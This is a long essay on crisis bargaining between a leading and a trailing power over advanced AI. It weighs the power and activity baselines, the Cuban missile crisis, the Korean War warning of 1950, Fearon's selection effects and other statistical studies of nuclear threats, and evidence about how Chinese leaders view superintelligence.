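| The leader will sabotage a laggard that catches up | Compellence: stop lawful work | Depends on which balance counts |

The last row shows a weakness in the power baseline. A laggard that catches up also changes the distribution of power. In late 2026, the leader can accurately say that it is preserving an existing order in which it is ahead, and the laggard can accurately describe the same order as one in which neither side can dominate.

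Critical risk is the same on either baseline, because it depends only on the differences between payoffs. The baseline may still affect how officials behave, since people often take larger risks to avoid a loss than to make an equal gain.

The baseline also affects what a government compares war with. Mueller points out in *Conventional Deterrence Redux* (2018) that deterrence has to make war look worse than the alternative, so a desperate state may attack even when it expects the war to go badly. Chinese leaders would probably hold back if they compared an attack with their present security, but they might attack if they compared it with the subordination they expected next year.

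### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962, both superpowers could claim to be defending the status quo. The Soviet Union had secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba. If the status quo meant what states were already doing, the Soviet Union was following precedent, because the United States had already stationed missiles in Turkey, also with its ally's consent. A Soviet statement of 23 October accused Washington of piracy and of claiming the right to make other states account for how they organised their defence. President Kennedy could argue that the missiles would shift the nuclear balance and that he was trying to restore it. Moscow could reply that the United States had far more missiles able to reach Soviet territory than the Soviet Union had able to reach America.

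Schelling describes the Cuban missile crisis as a failure of deterrence that forced Kennedy to attempt compellence. The United States had warned the Soviet Union not to put missiles in Cuba, but apparently the warning was unclear or not credible enough. Once the missiles had arrived, the Soviets could simply leave them there, and Kennedy had to make the next move. He chose a naval blockade. It could not remove the missiles, but it recovered some of the advantages of deterrence, because the American ships could take up position and wait. The Soviet government had about two days to decide whether its ships should risk a collision.

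The ships turned back. Khrushchev later withdrew the missiles in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a secret promise to remove the American missiles from Turkey. Schelling, who wrote before the secret promise became public, thought the comparison with Turkey had not been persuasive enough for Moscow to rely on, but Kennedy evidently took it seriously enough to make a concession.

By the activity baseline alone, the Soviet Union should have had the more credible position in the Cuban missile crisis, because it only had to leave its missiles where they were. The outcome shows that compellence can work against a nuclear power. It is weaker evidence that the power baseline decides such disputes, because the United States also had a large military advantage in the Caribbean and a larger nuclear arsenal.

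A laggard making demands about American data centres would be in a harder position than Kennedy was in the Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy could say exactly what he wanted removed, and the Soviet Union could remove it quickly. Because Cuba is an island, the US Navy could also surround it without touching Soviet territory. The nearest equivalent for China might be to cut off America's supply of advanced chips from Taiwan. That would put pressure on Washington gradually and leave it time to respond, but it would also start a confrontation over Taiwan, one of the few places the two countries might fight over anyway.

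### A leader that advances by small steps

Schelling illustrates salami tactics with a child whose parents have told him to stay out of the water. The child dips his feet in, then stands up, then wades, and soon his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

An AI project can advance in much the same way. MIRI expects AI's help to AI researchers to grow smoothly, so no single model has to mark the start of recursive self-improvement. Companies are doing the same thing as last year, training models, but power may have shifted a great deal without anyone being able to say when.

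Suppose the leader subordinates the laggard in twenty equal steps, each of which leaves the laggard 3 points worse off. If the laggard considers only the first step, it will accept a 3 per cent risk of war to prevent it. Even at the last step, when it is already at −57, it will accept only about 7 per cent. If it treated all twenty steps as one move, it would accept 60 per cent. The leader could therefore subordinate even a very resolved opponent if that opponent judged each step separately.

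Vague limits are a particular problem for threats of punishment. The American Interest's *The Case for Deterrence by Denial* (2015) warns that deterrence weakens as the trigger for retaliation becomes less clear. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that ambiguity can help. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has brought down the US power grid. But bringing down a power grid is a single dramatic act, which makes it easier to deter than developing a long series of slightly better models.

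Small steps can still fail. Schelling thinks the Soviet Union tried them in Cuba and misjudged how much Washington would tolerate. He suggests a state that can't define its limits precisely may benefit from a reputation for occasionally reacting when it doesn't have to.

The laggard can use small steps too. It might steal a file, later corrupt one, and eventually disable a cooling system, without ever doing enough to justify a war. Each act could slow the project a little even if the leader never gave in. The leader would then have the same trouble deciding when to retaliate as the laggard has deciding when to strike.

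### Whether either baseline has priority

The power baseline is better for judging why a laggard might be desperate, and the activity baseline is better for judging who has to act first. The activity baseline matters somewhat more for judging whether a threat is believable, because the leader's computers will keep running unless the laggard acts to stop them, regardless of who started the dispute. Having to act first makes the laggard's threat harder to believe than its stakes alone would suggest, especially if it would have to attack openly.

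That disadvantage shrinks once an exchange of sabotage begins. Schelling notes that once a situation is fluid, the side that held the disputed territory and the side that wanted it may use much the same strategies. MIRI also doubts that either government is satisfied with the present balance, since China wants to match or surpass the United States in technology and neither is likely to accept being the weaker power. If both see themselves as defenders, each may expect the other to back down.

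The laggard could make its task easier by objecting earlier. MIRI recommends drawing red lines around chip manufacturing and the concentration of computing power, mainly because other countries could monitor these activities. Objecting earlier also lets the laggard use deterrence, by demanding that the leader not build its next large data centre, instead of compellence, by demanding that it switch off an existing one. The leader might find the earlier threat easier to believe but harder to accept, because the data centre could also serve ordinary businesses.

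## What past crises show about stakes and power

If the side with more at stake tends to prevail, weak but determined states should beat strong ones fairly often. Political scientists have looked for this pattern in Cold War crises, colonial wars and more than a century of military threats, with mixed results, partly because nobody can observe a government's critical risk. Researchers instead use rough substitutes, such as whether a state has an alliance with the country under threat, or how close it is to the dispute.

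### Nuclear threats in the Cold War

In *Nuclear Blackmail and Nuclear Balance* (1987), the political scientist Richard Betts asked what leaders were thinking when they made nuclear threats, and whether the balance of interests or the balance of nuclear forces better explained what happened next. He studied about a dozen crises, from the Berlin blockade of 1948 to the American warnings over the Persian Gulf in 1980. He judged the stakes case by case from the historical record, without a numerical measure.

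Betts was not satisfied with either the balance of interests or the balance of nuclear forces as an explanation. The balance of interests is especially poor at explaining what happened over Quemoy and Matsu. Taiwan's Nationalist government controlled these small islands a few miles off the Chinese coast, and in the 1950s the United States hinted that it might use nuclear weapons to defend them. China surely cared more about islands so close to its own shore than the Americans did, but it did not invade. The balance of nuclear forces fits that outcome better, since China had no nuclear weapons at the time. But Betts found that American leaders felt much more vulnerable in the 1950s than people later remembered, so having far more warheads did not make them confident.

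Betts concluded that the presidents who made nuclear threats were not consciously bluffing, but were also not prepared to face the consequences if the threats failed. The concept of critical risk assumes that a government has some limit beyond which it would give in. These presidents seem to have made threats without working out where their limit was. Chinese leaders could likewise threaten an American AI project before deciding whether they would attack it, in which case even a perfect spy in Beijing could not tell Washington how resolved they were.

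A dozen cases are too few to settle the question, and Betts wrote before the Soviet archives opened, so he knew much more about American motives than Soviet ones. Judging stakes case by case also risks circular reasoning. A historian who decides that a government must have cared more because it held out longer will always find that the side with more at stake prevailed.

### Does the larger arsenal win?

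Two statistical studies published in *International Organization* in January 2013 seem to contradict each other. CNAS (2014) named them among the most widely discussed works of their kind. Kroenig (2013) found in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* that the state with more nuclear weapons is more likely to win a nuclear crisis. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) found in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* that nuclear weapons do not make compellent threats more likely to succeed.

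| | Kroenig | Sechser and Fuhrmann |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the state with more nuclear weapons win? | Do nuclear weapons help a state to compel others? |
| Cases | 52 observations from 20 crises between nuclear powers | More than 200 compellent threats by all kinds of states, 1918–2001 |
| Measure of stakes | How close each state is to the dispute | The kind of demand, such as territory or a change of leadership |
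| Success means | The state achieves its main aims | The target complies without serious fighting |
| Success rates | 54% with the larger arsenal, 15% with the smaller | About 20% for nuclear states, 32% for others |

Kroenig argues that a larger nuclear arsenal helps a state win crises by increasing its resolve, because a state that expects to suffer less in a nuclear war will run a higher risk of one. Suppose the leader's larger arsenal reduced its expected losses in a war from 100 to 70. Its critical risk would then rise from about 29 to about 36 per cent. To match a laggard at 60 per cent, it would have to expect to lose only about 27. So Kroenig's mechanism may be real but too weak to outweigh a large difference in stakes. He also finds some support for the idea that political stakes affect who wins.

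The 52 observations amount to fewer than 52 independent cases, because Kroenig counts each pair of opponents twice, once from each side, and some crises supply several pairs. Judging a handful of outcomes differently could change the result. Arsenal size may also be the wrong thing to measure. What matters may be whether a state's weapons would survive an attack, the alternative named in the title of Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev's paper on the dispute, *Survivability not Superiority*. On that view, neither China nor North Korea needs to match the American arsenal.

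Sechser and Fuhrmann call nuclear weapons "uniquely poor instruments of compellence". In their theory, a compellent threat works best when the challenger could seize what it wants by force, or could carry out the threat without much harm to itself. But a state can't use nuclear weapons to occupy a province, and any government that used one over a modest demand would suffer severe consequences.

Their comparison also has weaknesses. Most of the targets had no nuclear weapons, and most of the nuclear challengers never threatened to use theirs. When a nuclear state fails to get its way over a fishing zone or a border post, its arsenal may have had nothing to do with the dispute. Nuclear states may also make harder demands than other states, which would lower their success rate even if the weapons helped.

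Kroenig later traded criticisms with Sechser and Fuhrmann on Duck of Minerva, an international relations blog, but much of the contradiction between their findings comes from their asking different questions. Sechser and Fuhrmann compare states that have nuclear weapons with states that don't, and count only attempts to make another state change course. Kroenig (2013) compares larger with smaller arsenals when both sides have nuclear weapons, and in his data a state can win by keeping what it already has. Nuclear weapons could easily help a state keep what it has without helping it take more.

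An AI confrontation would partly resemble the cases in both studies. It would set two nuclear powers against each other, as in Kroenig's crises, and the leader has the larger arsenal. If the leader's project was already under way, the laggard would be making a compellent demand, as in Sechser and Fuhrmann's cases. Both studies are therefore somewhat discouraging for the laggard. Sechser and Fuhrmann's theory is less discouraging than their data, because sabotage nearly meets their two conditions. Wrecking the project gives the laggard most of what it wants without the leader's consent, and a covert cyberattack has few drawbacks for the attacker. The theory predicts that a Chinese threat to hack a data centre would work better than a Chinese threat of nuclear war over it.

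*How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) suggests a more general reason for the disagreement, which is that nuclear crises do not all work in the same way. Researchers have found that nuclear weapons have no effect on crises, a limited effect or a substantial one, depending on their methods and the cases they choose. If the article is right, an average over all nuclear crises would be a poor forecast for any particular one, and especially for a kind of crisis that has never happened.

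### Small countries that outlast large ones

The best-known evidence that the side with more at stake can beat a stronger opponent comes from wars, not crises. In *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (1975), Andrew Mack asked how the United States could lose in Vietnam, and how France and other colonial powers could lose to much weaker movements. He compared several such wars rather than a statistical sample. He measured a country's stakes by whether the enemy could threaten its survival.

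Ellsberg had attributed North Vietnam's resistance to how vital its leaders considered the struggle. Mack added that the stronger side cares less when the weaker side cannot invade it, as North Vietnam could not invade the United States. A government whose country is safe can't easily justify conscription and mounting deaths, so opposition grows at home. The weaker side can win the war without winning battles if it lasts until the stronger side gives up.

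But strong states usually win. Ivan Arreguín-Toft, in *How the Weak Win Wars* (2005), studied roughly 200 conflicts since 1800 between very unequal opponents and found that the stronger side won about 70 per cent of them. The weaker side had more at stake in most of these wars, so stakes alone can't explain why it won some and lost others. Arreguín-Toft argues that strategy explains the difference, because weak states and movements do much better when they avoid pitched battles and fight as guerrillas against a conventional army. Stakes also don't easily explain why the weaker side has won far more often since 1950 than it did in the nineteenth century, when conquest was no less terrible.

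Mack's argument only partly supports the laggard. A laggard that expects subordination resembles North Vietnam in what it stands to lose. But the weak side in Mack's wars fought at home and waited for a tired invader to leave. The laggard would have to attack the leader's homeland, which Americans would be far more willing to defend. The laggard also can't win by waiting, because delay helps the side whose project is still running. The leader might not feel safe either, because China, unlike North Vietnam, can destroy American cities.

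Mack's mechanism would fit the dispute much better if the leader spent years trying to keep the laggard from ever building advanced AI, through sabotage and blockade. The laggard would then be defending its own territory against a rival with other concerns. The longer the dispute lasted, the better the laggard's chances would be, unless the leader used that time to gain an unbeatable advantage.

### Why weak states refuse demands they could afford to meet

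Strong states often fail to get their way in crises short of war, even though most compellent threats are made against much weaker opponents. *Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010) examines why, using a model of crisis bargaining illustrated with the Soviet demands on Finland in 1939. In the model, the target cares about its reputation as well as the demand itself, because giving in once may invite further demands.

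A state's resolve can be much greater if it expects that yielding will bring more demands. Suppose a small state values war at −100 and meeting a demand at −5. If it expected no further demands, it would give in at any risk of war above 5 per cent. If it expects that yielding will bring five more demands of the same size, it values giving in at −30, and its critical risk is 30 per cent. A challenger that sees only the first demand might threaten a 10 per cent risk of war, think this was enough, and be surprised when the small state refused.

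In principle, a challenger could allow for this by asking for less or offering something in return. Sechser argues that strong challengers are the most likely to misjudge how much compensation the target needs. In October 1939, Stalin asked Finland for land near Leningrad, some islands and a naval base, and offered a larger but poorer piece of territory in exchange. Finland, with fewer than four million people to the Soviet Union's 170 million or so, refused the main demands, and the Red Army invaded at the end of November. Finland lost about a tenth of its territory in the peace of March 1940, more than Stalin had first asked for, but it remained independent. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had accepted Soviet bases in the autumn of 1939, and the Soviet Union had annexed all three by the following August.

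A model and one case can show how the mechanism might work, but not how often it does. The Finnish case also fits a simpler explanation, in which the target refuses because the demand endangers its survival. *Coercion, Survival, and War* argues that this is why US threats against weak states fail, drawing on thirty crises since the Second World War. It also argues that Washington sometimes knowingly makes demands that threaten a state's survival, because a refusal makes going to war easier diplomatically and politically. In some of these crises, therefore, the United States may not have badly wanted its threat to succeed, and counting them makes its failure rate look worse.

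Each side of the AI dispute would have the same fear about the other's demands. Schelling thought compellence needs some assurance to allay that fear, and *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) argues that deterrence needs it too. A severe threat from a distrusted opponent may therefore achieve less than a moderate one from an opponent that keeps its word.

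Sechser's argument explains why weak states refuse demands from stronger ones. In the MAIM proposal, the weaker side makes the demand and needs the leader to comply, so the argument does not make the laggard's threats more believable. If anything, it suggests that a government can refuse a demand even when the direct loss from complying looks small.

### How stakes can matter and seem not to

All of these studies look mainly at disputes that happened. *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests* (Fearon, 1994) shows why that can be misleading. If everyone knows that a state cares a great deal about something, most rivals will never challenge the state over it. The few that do will be unusually determined and therefore the hardest to deter.

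Suppose a hundred rivals might make a demand on the same state. Eighty are opportunists that would back down if the state threatened to fight, and twenty are determined enough to press on. Backing down in public is embarrassing, so an opportunist makes a demand only if it doubts that the state will resist. The demand could be for a border province that the state obviously values or for a distant island that its leaders rarely mention. The state answers every demand with a threat to fight.

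Nearly all the opportunists make no challenge over the province, and half of the determined rivals decide it is not worth a near-certain war. Half of the opportunists and all the determined rivals risk a challenge over the island.

| | Border province | Distant island |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals that make the demand | 12 | 60 |
| Opportunists that then back down | 2 | 40 |
| Determined rivals that press on | 10 | 20 |
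| Share of threats that work | 17% | 67% |

The province is safer than the island, since ten rivals in a hundred press on against the province and twenty against the island. The state's stakes in the province had most of their effect before any crisis began, by deterring 88 rivals from starting one. A researcher who studied only the crises would miss those 88, find that the state's threats worked far better over the island, and might wrongly conclude that having more at stake makes a threat less effective.

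Fearon tested the idea on 58 disputes since 1885 that Paul Huth and Bruce Russett collected. In each one, a challenger threatened a smaller state and a defender threatened to fight on that state's behalf. The challenger backed off in 34. Fearon took four signs of the defender's stakes that the challenger could have seen beforehand. He checked whether each predicted that the defender would fight if its threat failed, and whether each predicted that the threat would work. The table gives his correlations, which can range from −1 to 1.

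| Sign of the defender's stakes | Correlation with fighting after the threat failed | Correlation with the threat working |
|---|---|---|
| It is close to the smaller state | 0.44 | −0.17 |
| It has an alliance with the smaller state | 0.17 | −0.12 |
| It supplies the smaller state's arms | −0.20 | 0.14 |
| It trades heavily with the smaller state | 0.45 | 0.02 |

The first three signs fit Fearon's predictions. Defenders were more likely to fight for neighbours and allies, but their threats on behalf of these states were less likely to work. Defenders were less likely to fight for states they supplied with arms, but their threats were more likely to work. Trade is the exception. In Fearon's fuller analysis, it is associated with both more fighting and more successful threats. He suggests that if this is not an accident, challengers may have overlooked what trade revealed about the defender.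 Most of these correlations are weak, and the result for neighbours could be due to chance. Fearon's theory fits the data better than the usual claim that visible stakes make a threat work, but the data are far from proving it.

The same reasoning changes how to interpret the evidence about power. When a minor power challenged a major power's protégé, the major power's threat worked in 18 of 20 cases, while threats worked in fewer than half of the other disputes. Weak states know they are weak before they start a challenge, so weakness alone doesn't explain why they back down. Fearon argues that weak challengers choose issues on which the strong state might not bother to fight, as Iraq did over Kuwait in 1961, soon after Kuwait became independent of Britain. The major power's threat then works because the challenger learns that it had underestimated how much the major power cares.

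The pattern is similar for nuclear weapons. After 1945, threats worked in 12 of the 15 cases where the defender had nuclear weapons and in 2 of the 9 where it did not. Yet Fearon finds at most two cases, Berlin and Quemoy-Matsu, in which a nuclear threat might have persuaded the challenger to retreat. He thinks the difference arises because states seldom challenge a nuclear power over something it plainly values. Only one of the 15 nuclear defenders shared a border with the state it was protecting, compared with five of the nine others. If he is right, part of the apparent effect of power is due to stakes. Both 2013 studies try to correct for this statistically, but such corrections depend on guesses about crises that never took place.

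*Selection Effects and Deterrence* (Fearon 2002) illustrates the argument with German decisions in 1903 and 1914. After making inquiries in Washington, German diplomats expected no American resistance when Germany used gunboats to collect debts from Venezuela. President Theodore Roosevelt massed ships in the Caribbean and let veiled warnings reach Berlin. Germany accepted arbitration, although it had no strong reason to believe that Roosevelt would go to war. In July 1914, German leaders knew that supporting Austria-Hungary against Serbia might bring in Russia, and the chancellor apparently put the odds at about even. Russia's mobilisation convinced them that Russia would fight. This threat was more believable than Roosevelt's, but it failed because German leaders had already accepted the risk of war with Russia.

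The 2002 article also uses selection to explain a disagreement over the 58 disputes. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein reviewed Huth and Russett's cases and excluded most of them for lack of evidence that the challenger meant to attack or the defender meant to fight. Deterrence had succeeded in at most two of the ten that remained, and they concluded that leaders in a crisis do not behave rationally. Fearon replies that rational behaviour would produce a low success rate in these cases, because by keeping only the serious threats, Lebow and Stein had kept the disputes in which the challenger was least likely to give way.

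In the AI dispute, this argument removes a piece of evidence against the laggard but adds little in its favour. Studies that find only a weak effect of stakes do not show that the laggard's larger stakes would count for little, because stakes may have had their effect earlier, when governments decided whether to start a crisis. The absence of Chinese strikes on American data centres so far also does not show that China cares little about AI, because the United States so obviously has a large stake in its own territory that only a desperate government would attack it.

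The selection argument also applies to open threats. If China publicly threatened a data centre in Texas, it would do so knowing that the United States would probably resist. American officials should therefore assume that China was unusually determined, and that their own threats to retaliate would work less often than usual. Likewise, if the United States began an intelligence recursion after repeated Chinese warnings, it would already have taken those warnings into account, so repeating them would probably achieve little. Past confrontation also matters. In Huth and Russett's data, threats failed in 45 per cent of cases when the two opponents had faced each other in an earlier crisis, and in 11 per cent when they had not.

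### From islands and borders to data centres

In March 2026, while Iran was retaliating for American and Israeli attacks, Amazon said that drones had hit two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. The attacks show that fairly cheap weapons can disable a large commercial data centre, and that a state at war may consider one a legitimate target. They are much weaker evidence of the laggard's resolve. Iran was already under attack, so it had less to fear from escalation than a government at peace would. Neither host country has nuclear weapons. The data centres also provided ordinary cloud services in the region, so hitting them was not an attempt to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

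The older cases also differ from a dispute over AI in that very few of them set two nuclear powers against each other. Of the 15 nuclear defenders in Fearon's list, only one faced a nuclear-armed challenger. That was the Soviet Union in 1979, when China attacked Vietnam despite Soviet warnings. Kroenig's crises all involve two nuclear powers, but there are only 20 of them.

The data sets also leave out most of what a laggard would probably do first, because they record only public threats and visible military moves. A state that quietly corrupts a training run makes no demand and may never admit what it did, so its action would not appear in the data, whether or not it worked. The success rates therefore apply to an open ultimatum but not to a long campaign of hacking.

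In most past crises, governments could see what was at stake. Finnish ministers could measure on a map how much land Stalin wanted. Chinese leaders would have to judge what a future AI system might let the United States do to them, and their own experts would disagree. Researchers who find that visible stakes deter rivals have studied alliances and borders, which everyone can observe. Stakes that rest on a forecast may not deter rivals, even if the government that holds them is desperate.

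A state that gave in could also usually expect another chance. Within about a decade of the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet Union had built enough long-range missiles to match the American force. Khrushchev could withdraw from Cuba knowing that his country would have other chances. A government that believed it was about to lose its last chance would have much less reason to retreat. Hardly any of the crises in these studies involved a great power in that position.

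## How each side judges the other's stakes

A government willing to risk war to stop a rival's AI project gains little leverage from that willingness unless the rival recognises it. Stakes are the hardest part of resolve to see from outside. The United States can count Chinese missile silos by satellite, but it can't observe how much Xi Jinping would risk to avoid subordination. Xi may not know either. Betts found that American presidents made nuclear threats without being ready for what would follow if the threats failed.

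### Why stakes are hard to read

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) traces many wars to private information that governments have reasons to misrepresent. Each government knows better than its rival how much it cares about a dispute, and each can hope to get a better deal by exaggerating how much it cares. This helps explain how the uncertainty that can make war more likely in Powell's models could persist even between governments that talk constantly.

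In 2020, Egypt told the UN Security Council that the dam Ethiopia was building on the Blue Nile threatened its existence. Ethiopia kept building and opened the dam in 2025, and Egypt did not attack. Egypt may have exaggerated, or it may have meant what it said and thought a war would be worse, and Ethiopia could not tell which from the speeches.

A claim of this kind should change a rival's mind only a little. Suppose the leader thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the laggard is desperate rather than merely worried. A desperate laggard would certainly announce that its survival was at stake, and a worried one would do so 80 per cent of the time, because the announcement carries little risk. Hearing it should raise the leader's estimate only to about 56 per cent. If the announcement were so risky that only 20 per cent of worried governments would make it, the estimate would rise to about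 83 per cent.

Observers also tend to assume that other people see things as they do. In a 1977 study, the psychologist Lee Ross and two colleagues asked students to walk around campus wearing an advertising board. Those who agreed guessed that about 62 per cent of other students would agree too, while those who refused put the figure at about 33 per cent. An American official who is sure that the United States would never use superintelligence to overthrow the Chinese government may likewise assume that Chinese officials are sure of it.

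With AI, the two sides may not even agree about who is ahead. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so governments are likely to reach different conclusions about how it affects the balance of power. One side might also enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had hacked its systems, so both could expect to do well in a war.

### The warning of October 1950

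The best-known case of a strong state misjudging a weaker one's stakes comes from the Korean War. North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. By the end of September, US-led UN forces had driven the invaders back to the 38th parallel, the prewar border. The US government then had to decide whether to conquer the North, which borders China.

On 30 September, Zhou Enlai, China's premier and foreign minister, said publicly that the Chinese people would not stand by while imperialists invaded their neighbour. Shortly after midnight on 3 October, he summoned the Indian ambassador, K. M. Panikkar, and told him that China would enter the war if American troops crossed the parallel, but not if only South Korean troops did. The United States had no embassy in Beijing, so Indian and British diplomats relayed the message, which reached Washington within a day.

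President Truman distrusted the messenger, who he thought had often taken China's side. He also suspected that the warning was timed to frighten delegates to the UN General Assembly, which was about to vote on a resolution that would in effect approve the advance. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, complained that China was taking no risk by talking privately to an ambassador, since it could always deny what it had said. He told British officials that if the Chinese wanted to join the poker game, they would have to put more on the table.

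That objection was reasonable, and it matches the point in the calculation about claims that are easy to make. But American officials also had two worse reasons for discounting the warning.

American officials took China's weakness as a sign that it was unwilling to fight. China was poor and had just emerged from a civil war. It had no nuclear weapons, while the United States had about 300. On 12 October 1950, the CIA judged that a full-scale Chinese intervention in Korea was not probable that year unless the Soviet Union decided on a global war. It thought that China's leaders feared a war with the United States and that the best moment to intervene had passed. Three days later, General Douglas MacArthur, the UN commander, told Truman that there was very little chance of Chinese intervention.

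American officials also assumed that Beijing shared their view of American intentions. Truman and Acheson knew that they had no plans to invade China and had said so. In September, Acheson said on television that it would be sheer madness for China to enter the war, because its real problem was Soviet pressure on its northern territories. But Chinese leaders had seen Truman send the Seventh Fleet into the Taiwan Strait in June, which kept them from finishing their civil war, and an American army was now heading for their industrial north-east.

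American troops began crossing the parallel on 7 October. Chinese troops began crossing the Yalu River into Korea in secret on 19 October, attacked a few days later, and broke off in early November. MacArthur treated the pause as a sign of weakness and launched what he hoped would be a final offensive on 24 November. About 300,000 Chinese troops drove his forces out of North Korea within weeks and took Seoul in January 1951. The war lasted until July 1953 and ended close to where it had begun.

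China's leaders had not settled on fighting when Zhou gave his warning, so Washington was not simply refusing to listen to the truth. At almost the same time, Mao told the Soviet ambassador that China would not send troops for now. The leadership argued about the decision until the middle of October, partly because Stalin would not promise immediate air cover. An American spy in Mao's office on 3 October might well have reported that China was bluffing. Some historians, notably Chen Jian in *China's Road to the Korean War* (1994), also argue that Mao had reasons to fight beyond the safety of the border. If so, stopping at the parallel might not have kept China out.

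The case still supports the trailing power's side of the argument in one respect, because a much weaker state went to war over something it considered vital against a nuclear-armed opponent it could not retaliate against in kind. The case gives less reason to expect that a leading power will see this coming, since the warning failed even though it named a clear line on the map.

### How people weigh stakes against strength and reputation

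In *How Do Observers Assess Resolve?* (2021), the political scientists Joshua Kertzer, Jonathan Renshon and Keren Yarhi-Milo tested which clues people use to judge resolve. They showed about 2,000 American adults pairs of countries in a dispute and asked which country was more likely to stand firm. They randomly and independently varied features such as the countries' military strength, stakes, behaviour in earlier disputes, threats and troop movements, and type of government, which let them estimate how much each one changed people's answers.

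Capabilities, stakes, signals and past behaviour all substantially affected participants' judgments of resolve. The researchers describe ordinary citizens as "intuitive deterrence theorists" because they look for roughly the same things that are described in textbooks. Participants thought democracies were less resolved than autocracies, although many scholars have argued that democracies make more credible threats because voters punish leaders who back down.

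For an AI dispute, the most useful finding is that participants gave weight to strength and past behaviour even when they knew the stakes. A laggard with more to lose would seem more resolute because of its stakes, but its weakness would offset some of that. China's record could also count against it. Delaney warns that Washington might take a Chinese threat for a bluff because China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little. The Russian expression "China's last warning", meaning an empty threat, dates from the hundreds of formal protests that Beijing made about American military activity near its coast in the 1950s and 1960s. But the participants' view of autocracies would work in China's favour.

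The experiment makes the observer's task easier than it is in real life, because the description of each country told people how high its stakes were. In October 1950, American officials had to judge the other side's stakes for themselves and misjudged them.

Ordinary citizens also don't decide whether to go to war. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (2018), a related paper by the same three researchers, studied 89 current and former members of the Israeli parliament. Both public threats and military mobilisation made a country look more resolved to these politicians, as they did to the Israeli public. But the politicians differed considerably in how believable they found these signals, and the differences were more closely related to their general outlook on foreign policy than to their military or political experience. If this holds for other countries, a Chinese warning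 that convinces one American administration might not convince the next.

Historical research suggests that leaders may care less about reputation than the public does. Daryl Press's *Calculating Credibility* (2005) examined how German leaders judged Britain and France before the Second World War and how American and British leaders judged the Soviet Union over Berlin and Cuba. Press found that they looked mostly at the opponent's power and its interests in the dispute, and paid little attention to whether it had kept its word before. If Press is right, China's old warnings will harm it less than Delaney fears, but American officials will depend even more on their guess about what China has at stake.

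### What Chinese leaders believe about superintelligence

In an AI dispute, that guess is partly a guess about a forecast. Let b be the chance, in Chinese leaders' eyes, that an American superintelligence would subordinate China. If they expect to lose nothing otherwise, yielding is worth −60b to them on the earlier scale, and their critical risk is

60b / 100.

If the trailing power's leaders put the chance at 10 per cent, they would accept only a 6 per cent risk of war. They would accept a 29 per cent risk, the same as the leading power, if they put the chance at about 48 per cent.

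The formula depends on what Chinese leaders believe, whether or not they are right. Mueller makes the same point about deterrence in general, and the editors of Kreps and colleagues describe it as a distinction between strategic reality and strategic perception. A government that fears a disarming strike planned by AGI may attack to prevent it, even if such a strike is technically infeasible. Fearon's arguments about decoys and submarines would make China less dangerous to the United States only if Chinese leaders accepted them. Conversely, if superintelligence would end China's independence but none of its leaders believed this, China would have no reason to threaten anyone over it.

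The evidence about Chinese beliefs is mixed. Johnson (2025), writing for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, argues that the Communist Party pursues practical applications and frontier research together, because each supports the other. This contradicts the common view that the Party cares only about applications. Local governments began AGI pilot projects in 2020, and Shanghai had defined separate subfields of AGI by April 2025. That month, Xi urged the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI.

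Xi's Chinese phrase, *zhanling xianji*, means something closer to seizing the early opportunity or the initiative, and officials use such language about many industries. An American reader who knows the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" could easily mistake Xi's words for an allusion to it.

The Wire China gives the opposite interpretation, that China's AI plans centre on long-term development. It notes that after Chinese models caught up with Western ones in 2024, the government responded by promoting wider use of AI through its AI+ Initiative, and it found no sign of an AGI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

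CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026) is more recent and falls between the two. It considers four interpretations of Chinese policy and concludes that the truth is a messy mixture of them all. AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, but it does not guide the Chinese AI community as it does Silicon Valley, and it might never do so. In October, Rendall and colleagues likewise found that China was not obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it wanted to beat the United States to superintelligence. They add that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

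Chinese officers do think about the military side of AGI. *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' newspaper, has published an article on AGI and warfare by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng of the National Defense University, according to *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI*. It appeared in a long-running column on warfare with AI, which had reached more than 70 instalments by April 2023. Its publication shows that officers are allowed to discuss AGI's military use openly, but not that anyone who could order an attack agrees with the article.

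Most of this evidence is about whether China wants to build AGI, but the laggard's stakes depend on whether China fears an American AGI. A Chinese government could spend its money on factory robots and still be alarmed by an American laboratory's work. Egypt, similarly, had no wish to build a dam on the Blue Nile but was very worried about Ethiopia's.

The two beliefs probably go together to some extent, because a government that thinks superintelligence is impossible has no reason to chase it or fear it. Delaney reports that influential people in China are more likely than influential Americans to doubt that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, will lead to superintelligence. If the doubters are wrong, China may notice the danger very late. Delaney expects Chinese intelligence to follow American progress closely, but he observes that stealing a laboratory's results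 is much easier than predicting how they will affect the balance of power.

On present evidence, China's leaders probably don't yet put b anywhere near 48 per cent, so their critical risk over an American AI project is probably well below the 60 per cent in the earlier example. Their private views could be quite different from their speeches, however. A single alarming demonstration might also change their forecast, and so raise their critical risk, within weeks.

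### What Americans think China fears

Many Americans have judged China by their own beliefs about AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how three ideas became popular among US policymakers after the release of ChatGPT: AGI would come soon, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever got it first would dominate for good. Combined with the existing rivalry with China, these ideas led to a strategy of doing everything possible to keep China from getting AGI first.

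Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story that China is racing for superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies. Rendall and colleagues compare this with earlier cases in which groups that had inside information and stood to gain from competition exaggerated a foreign threat. Some of the people who tell the story surely believe it.

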